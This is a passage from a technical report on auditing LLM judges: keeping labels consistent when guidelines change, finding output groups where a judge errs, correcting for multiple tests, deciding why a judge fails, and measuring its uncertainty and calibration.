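When a criterion changes, annotators don't have to regrade everything. If they relax it, outputs that passed still pass, so they need to revisit only the outputs that failed because of it. If they tighten a criterion or add one, outputs that failed still fail, so they need to recheck only those that passed. Error-type counts may still change among the earlier failures, which could also break the new rule. Developers can merge two error types without rereading any outputs, but splitting one requires rereading the outputs or the critiques. These are good reasons to keep the critiques and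 store the guideline version with every label.

Revising what counts as an error can open gaps in a set that seemed complete. Suppose the annotators in the invented example decide that skipping an obvious step is acceptable. They would have to recheck the 55 outputs marked "unsupported step". If they relabelled 5 of the 12 code outputs as valid, the remaining 7 would fall below the threshold of 10 for that combination of task and error type.

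Later work treats such revisions as routine maintenance. In Luo and Gao's system, a judge and a person label each sampled conversation independently, and a more experienced reviewer settles disagreements. The result may be a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge. Luo and Gao also version the reference labels and audit them again, since experts sometimes revise their own decisions.

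Over repeated audits, the judge became much better at detecting failures that were the agent's own fault. The share of real failures it flagged minus the share of other conversations it wrongly flagged rose from −0.02 to 0.55. But the guidelines, the judge, the annotators' training and the audit samples all changed during the same period, so Luo and Gao don't attribute the gain to any one of them. Part of it may come from clearer criteria rather than a better judge.

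Fixed labels help to separate changes in the judge from changes in the criteria. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set, a held-out collection of outputs whose human labels never change. If the judge's scores on those outputs move, the judge must have changed, because the outputs and labels have not. When the criteria are revised, however, some anchor labels will be wrong by the new standard. Annotators can keep the original labels and add a second label to each output under the new criteria. Scoring both the old and the retrained judge against the new labels shows whether retraining improved the judge, because both are held to the same criteria.

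## Finding groups of outputs where the judge is often wrong

The number of labelled examples of a kind of output does not reliably predict how well a judge does on it, so slice analysis starts from the judge's mistakes. Developers run the judge on outputs that have trusted verdicts and were not in its training set, mark each of the judge's verdicts right or wrong, and look for groups of outputs where the errors are concentrated.

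*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets two requirements for such a group. The model's average loss on it must exceed the overall average by a chosen margin, and its members must have enough in common for a person to interpret the group. The search needs held-out data because models often fit their training examples almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group. A team with a small labelled set can use cross-validated verdicts. In the invented example from the first section, these would contain about 68 errors: 34 in maths, 22 in code and 12 in document questions. Half the errors are in maths, where the judge is most accurate, so reading them in no particular order would draw attention away from document questions.

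The three main methods below date from 2022 to 2024. Their creators tested them on image classifiers and small text classifiers, so the results are dated and are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a current judge. Researchers still use them for comparison, as *CB-SLICE* (2026) does with Domino.

### Domino: clustering embeddings together with errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, describe a method with three steps:

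1. Embed each held-out output. Domino uses a model that places images and text in the same space, so that it can later match groups to phrases. For a text judge, an ordinary text embedding should do.
2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the outputs as coming from several overlapping groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of trusted verdicts and its own mix of judge verdicts.
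3. Describe each group. Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

The second step chooses the groups that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j π_j × N(z_i; m_j, C_j) × [P_j(y_i) × P_j(ŷ_i)]^γ

Here z_i is the embedding of output i, y_i is its trusted verdict, and ŷ_i is the judge's verdict. Group j contains a share π_j of the outputs, N is a normal density with mean m_j and covariance C_j, and P_j gives the frequency of each verdict in the group. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each output is to belong to each group and updating the groups to fit those estimates.

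The exponent γ sets how much the verdicts affect the grouping. For example, the embedding of an invalid output that the judge accepted might fit two groups of equal size equally well. In group A, 90% of outputs are invalid and the judge accepts 90%. In group B, a third are invalid and the judge accepts two thirds. The verdict terms are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A and 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22 for B. At γ = 0 the verdicts have no effect. At γ = 1 the output is 3.6 times as likely to belong to A as to B, and at γ = 2 it is about 13 times as likely. A very high γ produces groups of errors that may have little else in common.

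A small labelled set limits how detailed the model can be. With 100-dimensional embeddings, each group's full covariance has 5,050 values to estimate, which is far too many for 600 outputs. Developers would have to compress the embeddings to a few dimensions first.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Each setting had a planted group on which the model did worse because the group was rare in training, an irrelevant feature correlated with the label, or many of the group's labels were wrong. They counted how many of the ten members that Domino ranked highest in a group belonged to the planted one. Domino identified the planted group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

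On photographs, embeddings from the last layer of the trained classifier did almost 15 points worse than independent embeddings, which is another reason not to rely on a judge's own hidden states. A simple baseline that sorted examples by true and predicted label also beat Domino's mixture model on photographs when an irrelevant feature caused the errors. The equivalent for a judge is to read the wrongly accepted outputs together and the wrongly rejected ones together, which is a sensible first step and needs no special software.

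### InfEmbed: clustering by influence on training examples

Outputs can look alike and still go wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group outputs by which training examples affect them. The influence of a training example z′ on a held-out output z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if developers removed z′ and retrained:

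influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each output has one influence value per training example, so InfEmbed compresses each output's values into a vector of about 100 numbers and then clusters the vectors with k-means.

The effect is easiest to follow if only the model's last layer counts. Two outputs then tend to fall into the same group when this product is large:

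(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × x·x′

Here x is the model's last-layer vector for an output, y is the trusted verdict written as (1, 0) for valid or (0, 1) for invalid, and p is the judge's pair of probabilities. If the judge gives an invalid output a 90% chance of being valid, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9). The first factor is 1.62 for two such errors, and −1.62 for one such error paired with a valid output that the judge rejects with equal confidence. Confident errors of the same kind therefore end up in the same group if the judge represents them similarly.

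On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause of error. For rare groups in photographs, its precision was 0.65, compared with Domino's 0.40. On SpotCheck, a set of synthetic images with planted weaknesses, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses, while PlaneSpot, the best earlier method, found 85%, but InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, at 15% compared with 7%.

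InfEmbed uses the trusted verdicts to form its groups, so some groups have very low accuracy by construction. Wang and colleagues applied it to a classifier of news stories that made 475 errors on 7,600 test items. Nine groups, with 452 items and an overall accuracy of 3%, contained over 90% of the errors. One of these groups consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier had labelled "world", perhaps because they mentioned a country. Business stories that mentioned a country and were classified correctly were probably in other groups, so developers can learn little from this group's 0% accuracy about such stories in general.

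InfEmbed's most useful feature for a judge may be its list of "opponents", the training examples that most increase the loss on a group. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added an artificial signal, such as a tag or a stripe, to all training X-rays from one age group. About 80% of the opponents of the worst resulting group carried the signal. Developers could similarly use opponents to find mislabelled or misleading examples in a judge's training set. The method requires the judge's weights and training data, whereas Domino needs only the verdicts.

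### What people infer from discovered groups

A group is useful for targeted labelling only once someone can describe it, and the description may be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student looked at 12 groups of photographs on which an object detector had done badly and, for each group, described the kind of photograph they thought the detector did badly on. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a baseline that picked errors at random.

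The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description, as a sample of the complete group. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on the sample was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object. For 136 of the 180 descriptions they found at least 15 matching photographs. Of these descriptions, 51% were correct: 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. (The 73% doesn't conflict with Domino's 36% in the earlier test, which asked whether it had found one particular planted group.)

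Descriptions of coherent groups were about as likely to be correct as descriptions of groups in general. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs displayed fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms tend to select errors, so the photographs they display don't represent the whole group. Suppose 100 held-out outputs contain a table and the judge is wrong on 15 of them, not much more than its usual 11%. An algorithm might show developers 20 of these outputs, including all 15 errors. The developers would all notice the tables, and the error rate would appear to be 75%.

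The students also often disagreed with each other. The three students who saw the same Domino or PlaneSpot group gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and three different descriptions in 30%. It therefore makes sense to have two or three people describe each group independently, and to treat each distinct description as a separate candidate.

### SemSlicer: defining groups in words

To check a description, developers need to find the outputs that match it, including those the judge got right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) built SemSlicer for this in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*. The user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes/no question that a language model answers for every text. In the most accurate fully automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo answers the question for eight examples, and a smaller model, Flan-T5-XXL, uses them as a guide for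 the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four text datasets that already recorded which texts belonged to each group. The automatic version's average F1 score was 71.6%, and a version in which a person helped write the question reached 75.9%. A classifier did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, and the automatic version flagged all seven, with one false alarm. The estimated cost was about $1.70 per group for 6,000 comments, compared with $432 for crowdworkers.

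Mistakes about which texts belong to a group can still distort the measured accuracy. A toxicity classifier was right 93.5% of the time overall, but 75% of the time on the recorded group of comments that mention Black people and 79% on SemSlicer's version of that group. Texts that don't belong will often make a classifier look more accurate on a weak group than it is. However, the researchers read 40 texts that SemSlicer had added to four groups and thought 24 did belong, so some of the apparent mistakes were not SemSlicer's.

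For a judge, the criterion should describe something visible in the task or output, such as "the answer quotes a document". To apply a criterion like "the answer contains an unsupported claim", the language model would have to do the judge's job. Developers can also apply a criterion to the unlabelled comparison pool to find more outputs in the group to label.

Some groups are hard to describe in words. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) simulated a method in which annotators confirm whether selected texts belong to a group and a small classifier learns to recognise the rest. On online comments, the method needed 250 confirmations out of a possible 12,504 to identify one group with 85.8% accuracy. Groups with characteristic words, such as comments about women, were easier to identify than groups based on readers' reactions, such as sadness.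 The groups were attributes already present in the dataset, so the study didn't test whether the method can discover an unknown weakness.

### Judge–human agreement by cluster

In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) looked for groups of query-document pairs that language-model judges often got wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, decided whether each document was relevant to its query. The data contained about 20,600 pairs with human verdicts, covering 97 queries.

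Mohtadi and Demartini embedded each query and document together, clustered the embeddings, and only then compared the judges' verdicts with the human ones in each cluster. The clusters therefore do not depend on the judges' errors, which avoids the selection problem in Johnson and colleagues' study. For each query, Mohtadi and Demartini measured how much each judge's agreement with humans differed between the clusters where it was highest and lowest. They flagged the query if this difference was unusually large, by their criteria, for at least two judges.

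They then read the ten worst queries in each of two datasets. The judges often interpreted requests for definitions too narrowly. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, people had accepted passages about two breathing devices, but the judges rejected them. The judges also mistook the sense of some words, for instance by taking "nonconformity" in "nonconformity in earth science" to mean social opposition.

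The clustering algorithm left isolated pairs without a cluster. Agreement was more consistent on these pairs than on those inside the dense clusters, so an output's isolation in embedding space may be a poor guide to whether a judge will get it wrong.

Chance could explain some of the differences between clusters. If a judge had an 85% chance of agreeing with people on any document, and a query had ten documents in each of four clusters, agreement in the best cluster would still exceed agreement in the worst by about 22 points on average. Mohtadi and Demartini report no comparison with the differences that chance would produce, so the patterns they found are best treated as tentative until confirmed.

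Their measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, can also be misleading. They chose it because kappa can fall to around zero when nearly all documents are irrelevant, even if the judge and people usually agree. But if people call two of 40 documents relevant and the judge calls two different ones relevant, AC1 is 0.89 because the two agree on the other 36, although the judge has missed every relevant document. Kappa is −0.05. Whichever measure it uses, an audit should also report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each group.

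Planned groups are simpler to analyse. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a hate-speech judge agreed with people on 788 of 900 outputs, 100 chosen at random from each of nine text generators. For one generator, OPT, most of the disagreements were harmless texts that the judge had called hateful, so labelling more harmless OPT outputs or clarifying the definition of hate may be worth trying before anything more complicated.

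### How many bad groups to expect by chance

An accuracy of 60% measured on 30 held-out outputs has a 95% confidence interval of about 18 points either side, or 42% to 75% by the more exact method used in the first section. Even with 100 outputs, the margin is about 10 points.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If developers test 40 groups on which the judge is no worse than average, each at the 5% level, they will get two false alarms on average. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the probability of at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − α)^m for m independent tests at level α. For 40 tests at the 5% level, that is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

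The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.125% per group, but it makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Suppose the judge's true error rate is 30% on one group and its overall error rate is 11.35%, as on the invented labelled set. With 30 outputs from that group, the uncorrected test flags the group if the judge makes at least seven errors, which happens 84% of the time. The corrected test requires at least ten, which happens 41% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

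Neither correction works if developers count only the groups that a clustering algorithm reports, because the algorithm used the errors to choose them. Developers can estimate the effect of this selection by shuffling the judge's verdicts among outputs that have the same task and the same trusted verdict, then rerunning the whole search. If the worst group in the shuffled data usually looks as bad as the worst group in the real data, the search has found nothing convincing.

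### Confirming a group and estimating its accuracy

It is safer to use the search only to propose groups, then test those groups on new labels. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) accepts slice discovery methods as sources of candidate groups if the candidates are validated separately. Developers write down the group's definition, draw matching outputs at random from the comparison pool and have annotators label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If a search over 40 groups yields five candidates, the correction for multiple comparisons on the new labels needs to cover only five tests. Sixty new labels per candidate would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if the judge's accuracy is 60%.

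Some groups have no sharp boundary. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models, scores how strongly each item matches a group's description and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps a description only if the correlation is at least 0.5 and statistically significant. If a judge was wrong only on the few outputs someone happened to notice, the description of that group would probably fail this test.

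Until new labels arrive, developers can reduce the effect of noise by shrinking each group's accuracy towards the overall mean:

shrunk accuracy = (n × group accuracy + m × overall accuracy) / (n + m)

The group has n outputs, and m sets how strongly the overall mean pulls on the estimate. With an overall accuracy of 88.65% and m = 20:

| Outputs in group | Observed accuracy | Shrunk accuracy |
|---|---|---|
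| 5 | 40% | 79% |
| 30 | 60% | 71% |
| 300 | 60% | 62% |

After shrinkage, the group of five goes from most to least worrying. The right value of m depends on how much true accuracy varies between groups. A common choice is m = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true accuracies. A value of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points. Developers should choose m using groups fixed in advance, because shrinkage corrects for small samples but not for the bias introduced when an algorithm builds a group around the errors.

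### Why the judge is wrong on a group

A confirmed weakness may have nothing to do with the number of labelled examples. Four causes are worth separating, and it is cheapest to test them roughly in this order:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Give annotators exactly what the judge receives, then add the missing material | People also do badly until they have the material |
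| Wrong labels | Have new annotators label the outputs without access to earlier verdicts | The new verdicts often match the judge's |
| Task beyond the judge's ability | Train a stronger model on the same labels | The stronger model does much better |
| Too few examples | Add labels from the group and retrain | Error keeps falling as the number of labels grows |

Missing information is the first thing to check for, because supplying it may remove the need for new labels, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. If the judge has to decide whether an answer matches a document it never receives, more labels will mostly teach it to guess from the answer's style.

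Both the held-out outputs and the training set can have wrong labels. In Wang and colleagues' news experiment, the classifier agreed with the labels on only 3% of a group of 139 stories. Most were labelled "science/technology" and the classifier called most of them "business", but many were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong. Wrong held-out labels can make the judge look worse than it is. The judge may also have learned mistakes from wrong training labels, and relabelling only the held-out outputs won't fix that.

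Agreement between annotators helps narrow down why a judge disagrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Inconsistent rating is therefore an unlikely explanation for large disagreements with the judges, although all nine people could share a misunderstanding. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same cultural questions. On task quality, the judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other, but on two subjective criteria the figures were only 58% and 66%. A large gap thus remained on the subjective criteria even after accounting for disagreement among people.

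Outputs where many judges disagree with the trusted verdict are a good place to start relabelling. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset where all 32 judges disagreed with the accepted answer. If the judges' errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The labels could be wrong, or the items could be hard for every model.

The stronger-model test is similarly ambiguous. A stronger model may succeed because it needs fewer examples, in which case the original judge might also succeed with more labels. If both models fail, the task may be too hard for both, or there may still be a problem with the labels or input. The retraining test is the most direct but takes the most resources.

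### Adding labels and retraining

Developers label a random sample of outputs from the group and set some aside for testing. They add the rest to the training set in stages, retrain the judge at each stage and plot its error on the test outputs against the number added. They also need a control that adds equally many labels from elsewhere, because any extra data might help. For the invented judge's document questions, the results might be:

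| Labels added | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, labels from document questions | 40% | 35% | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| Error, labels from other tasks | 40% | 39% | 39% | 38% | 37% |

This would be good evidence of a shortage of document examples. If the first row had stayed near 40%, developers should suspect one of the other causes. A curve that falls to 30% and then levels off suggests that the new labels solved part of the problem and that the rest comes from the constant term δ in Rolf and colleagues' model of group error. Retraining results can vary by chance, so developers should repeat every stage with several random seeds and different samples of the new labels.

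Published examples usually report a single point on such a curve. *HiBug2* (2025) describes fine-tuning an image classifier on 20 images from one weak group. Accuracy improved on that group and on other weak groups that shared an attribute with it, such as the object's colour. Errors in groups with different descriptions may therefore have a common cause, so a team with several candidate groups should retrain on one and measure all of them before paying for more labels.

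More labels won't help if they contain the same shortcut that misled the judge, as in Xu and Gao's agent logs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports features that predict the labels in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected replies. The strongest predictor in the safety part was the wording of apologetic refusals, with an odds ratio of 161. The analysis didn't involve a judge, so it shows shortcuts that a judge could learn from these labels, but not whether any judge has learned them.

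*RewardExplainer* (2026) used a reward model's own scores on 50 pairs of responses to identify six possible biases, including a preference for redundant elaboration. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these biases improved their results on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy. This supports choosing examples by the suspected cause of error, although better results on bias tests don't establish that errors fell on ordinary traffic.

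### Regions with no labelled outputs

Slice analysis cannot find a judge's weakness on a kind of output for which there are no trusted verdicts. Wang and colleagues call this a major limitation of InfEmbed, since the held-out data must include the kind of error developers want to detect. The hypothetical labelled set contains no maths or code outputs with invented sources, so searching it cannot reveal how the judge handles them. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give a false sense of security for similar reasons, and advise also testing on representative, accurately labelled data.

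If annotators label 600 randomly drawn outputs, a kind of output that makes up 1% of the pool would supply about six of them. If the judge were wrong on half of that kind, it would make about three errors, too few for any of these methods to distinguish from noise. Embedding distances and uncovered patterns can suggest which kinds of output have few or no labels, but annotators have to label outputs of those kinds before anyone can measure the judge's accuracy on them.

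## Measuring the judge's uncertainty

Annotators can label only a small part of the comparison pool, but developers can compute the judge's uncertainty for every output in it. Some of that uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more labelled examples could reduce it. The rest is aleatoric and will remain however many examples annotators label, for instance because competent people disagree about the verdict. The available signals differ in cost and in what makes them high:

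| Signal | Cost beyond one verdict | When it shows high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | None | The two verdicts have similar probabilities |
| Repeated samples | One more run per sample | The verdict changes with the reasoning the judge happens to write |
| Separately trained judges | One more training run and one more verdict per judge | The labels leave the verdict open, so it depends on the training run |
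| Bayesian last layer | One matrix, then a short calculation per output | The output has features that few labelled examples share |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | The judge writes a low number |

Developers can test any of these on held-out outputs with trusted verdicts. A signal is calibrated if its numbers match how often the judge is right, so that about 90% of verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

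ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting bin b by n_b/N, its share of the N verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 65%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the two bins have equal weight, so the ECE is 10%.

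A badly calibrated signal can still rank verdicts well, tending to give wrong ones lower confidence than right ones. This is enough to order outputs for annotators. Calibration matters when developers apply a fixed cut-off or combine several judges' probabilities.

### Signals from a single judge

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the logits of the two verdict tokens into a probability:

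p(valid) = e^(z_valid) / (e^(z_valid) + e^(z_invalid))

If the judge's logits are 4 for "valid" and 1 for the other label, the probability of "valid" is about 95%. Getting this probability takes almost no extra computation, but logits aren't available for some commercial models.

Token probabilities can be informative even on unfamiliar data. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, averaged the entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is) over all the tokens in a judgment. They ran JudgeLM, a fine-tuned judge, on a test set made for a different judge. JudgeLM was right on 78% of the half of the test set with the lowest entropy, compared with 68% of a random half.

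A judge's token probabilities may stop signalling uncertainty when it writes out its reasoning first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one such safety judge and found that 99.8% of its verdict scores were at 0 or 1. *VERDI* (2026) reports that the token probability can stay near 1 even when the reasoning contradicts the verdict. Its method instead checks whether the intermediate conclusions support the verdict, which way the evidence leans and whether quoted evidence exists. A small logistic regression turns these checks into a confidence score without another call to the judge, but developers need labelled outputs to fit it.

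If a judge gives a bare verdict, sampling it several times only re-estimates the token probability with added noise. At a true probability of 70%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 points. If the judge reasons first, repeated samples show how much the verdict varies with the reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, new reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. The judge's average F1 on text replies was about 0.79, which corresponds to roughly one error for every two harmful replies it correctly flagged. Most of its errors must therefore have been the same from sample to sample, so disagreement between samples would not have revealed them.

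Sampling is also slow. The reasoning judge took about 10 seconds per verdict on one GPU, while a judge that gave only a label took 68 milliseconds. Five samples for each of the 10,000 outputs in the invented pool would take about 140 hours, while a single pass with the label-only judge would take 11 minutes. The label-only judge's probabilities were also more useful. When it referred the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The two judges differed in base model and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

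Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect from a commercial model, since developers only have to ask for a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that it isn't interchangeable with token probability, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites several studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and notes that little is known about how models produce their stated confidence.

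There is little evidence that a judge's stated confidence can be read as a probability on new kinds of input. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models answered each question several times, and the researchers averaged the stated confidence of the answers that agreed with the majority. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6% on familiar kinds of question and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. Training the models to state better-calibrated confidence lowered these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models were rating their own answers, and a judge's confidence in its verdict on someone else's answer could be better or worse calibrated.

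The wording of the request may matter too. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and compared asking the judge how confident it was with asking how likely its answer was to be correct. Developers can run the same comparisons on their own labelled set, and should then keep the wording fixed.

### Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 from one judge could mean that the output is ambiguous or that the judge was trained on too few relevant examples. Training several judges on the same labels, with different random seeds or base models, helps to distinguish the two. The judges should give similar probabilities if the labels include enough relevant examples, but otherwise their verdicts will depend on the seed or base model.

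Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a score for this:

score = H(average p) − average of H(p)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of a yes/no prediction in bits. It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the prediction is certain. The score is the mutual information between the output's unknown verdict and the model's parameters, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters from learning the verdict. Houlsby and colleagues average over every setting of the parameters that is plausible given the labels. Averaging over a few separately trained judges roughly approximates this.

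| Four judges' probabilities of "valid" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in the first three rows, so entropy alone does not distinguish them. Of the first two, only the second suggests that more labels would help, because the judges are individually confident but disagree, and the existing labels have not determined which verdict is right. Houlsby and colleagues point out that choosing by entropy alone can mean repeatedly labelling outputs whose verdicts are inherently noisy.

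A score of 0 in the first row is weaker evidence that labels would be useless. Competent people may disagree about the output, but the judges may also lack a source document they need, or share a base model that gives 0.5 for anything unfamiliar. A cheap check is to give several annotators the document and ask each for a verdict. If they all agree, that rules out disagreement among competent people as the explanation.

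The third row shows why calibration matters. Suppose two judges should output 0.7 and two should output 0.3, but all four are overconfident and output 0.95 or 0.05 instead. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.71, so uncertainty that is mostly aleatoric looks epistemic. Developers should calibrate each judge before combining their probabilities.

Disagreement between judges also misses the errors they share. Huang and colleagues trained three judges on the same labels, one of them from a base model about 20 times smaller than the others. On a test set built like the training data, the judges' scores correlated at 0.95–0.98 with each other but only about 0.81–0.85 with the reference scores, so the judges shared much of their error. A shortcut in the labels, like the one in Xu and Gao's agent logs, could cause every judge to make the same mistake with confidence.

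Using judges with different base models seems better than running one judge repeatedly. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent runs. Averaging different models brought the scores closer to the reference than averaging repeated runs of one model, because repetition cancels random variation but not a model's bias. Errors were strongly correlated within some families, up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models. These judges worked from written instructions and had not been trained on a common labelled set, so their disagreement reflects differences between models as well as gaps in labels.

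### A Bayesian estimate on the last layer

Training five judges takes five times as much compute as training one. An alternative that uses less keeps most of the judge fixed and estimates uncertainty only in its last layer. That layer computes a score by multiplying a vector x, computed from the task and output, by a vector of weights. A Bayesian last layer keeps a range of plausible weights instead of the single set that ordinary training finds. This range is usually described by a normal distribution with mean m and covariance V, which gives the output's score a mean of μ = m·x and a variance of s² = xᵀVx.

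For a logistic last layer, a standard method called the Laplace approximation gives

V⁻¹ = αI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled outputs, p_i is the judge's probability for output i, I is the identity matrix, and α sets how close to zero we expect the weights to be before seeing any labels. If a feature equals 1 in 400 labelled outputs, each with a probability of 0.9, and doesn't overlap with other features, then with α = 1 the variance of its weight is 1 / (1 + 400 × 0.09), or about 0.027. A feature that appears in no labelled output keeps a variance of 1, so the scores of outputs with that feature are much less certain.

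Houlsby and colleagues derived an approximation that converts the mean and variance into mutual information without sampling any weights:

score ≈ H(Φ(μ / √(s² + 1))) − C / √(s² + C²) × exp(−μ² / (2(s² + C²)))

C is √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula was developed for classifiers that use Φ to turn scores into probabilities, so developers using a logistic layer need to multiply its μ and s by about 0.63 first. If μ is 0 after this step, the average prediction is 0.5 for any s, but the score is about 0.005 bits when s is 0.1 and about 0.67 bits when s is 3. For a reward model that compares two responses, developers can replace x with the difference between the responses' vectors.

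The method has two weaknesses. The last layer of a language model often has several thousand features, but 600 labels can constrain at most 600 directions among them. The arbitrary value of α then largely determines the uncertainty, unless developers first compress the vectors to a few dozen features. The calculation also treats the earlier layers as correct. If they give an unfamiliar invalid output almost the same vector as familiar valid ones, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

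### Confident errors far from the labelled examples

A judge's probability depends on how far an output lies from the judge's decision boundary, the line between the two verdicts. It doesn't depend on the distance to the nearest labelled example. Suppose the labelled outputs have log-odds between −3 and 3, which correspond to probabilities between about 5% and 95%. If the judge has learned to associate formal notation with validity, an unfamiliar output with far more notation might have log-odds of 9, or a probability of about 99.99%. Four judges that learned the same association would agree, and their mutual-information score would be close to zero.

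Liu and colleagues took 100 unsafe requests, replaced each reply with a single space and asked safety judges to assess the reply. A blank reply is harmless, but Llama-Guard3 gave "unsafe" an average probability of 84%. Its training data probably contained few blank replies, and its verdict seems to have depended on the request rather than the reply.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, produced a more extreme failure by adding random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier used. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7% on a balanced set of online comments, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The noise often moved comments across the classifier's decision boundary and left them no closer to it than before. The paper describes the change as a rotation of about 1°, but its own formula gives about 30° for each embedding. The result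 illustrates that confidence can stay fairly high when accuracy collapses, but with noise that large, it gives little idea of how often ordinary model updates cause such a collapse.

Low uncertainty therefore doesn't prove coverage. In the invented example, the judge might accept maths answers that cite made-up sources with 95% confidence, because the labelled set contains no such answers. The embedding distances described earlier may help find such outputs. Developers need a random audit sample to estimate how often the judge is confidently wrong.

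### Calibration on changed inputs

Liu and colleagues tested nine safety judges on 12 public datasets. Most were overconfident, and even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for user requests and 11.4% for model replies. Calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. On adversarial data, one HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 3.0% for replies from Qwen and 30.1% for replies from Solar. A judge with a high F1 score could still be poorly calibrated. On adversarial requests, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

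Those judges date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones do better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 8.8% on held-out benchmarks for their own judge and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. Their judge compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" explain the whole text, instead of predicting a single verdict token. They also measure the share of all examples that a judge gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Developers should track this share because annotators who review uncertain outputs first may never reach these errors.

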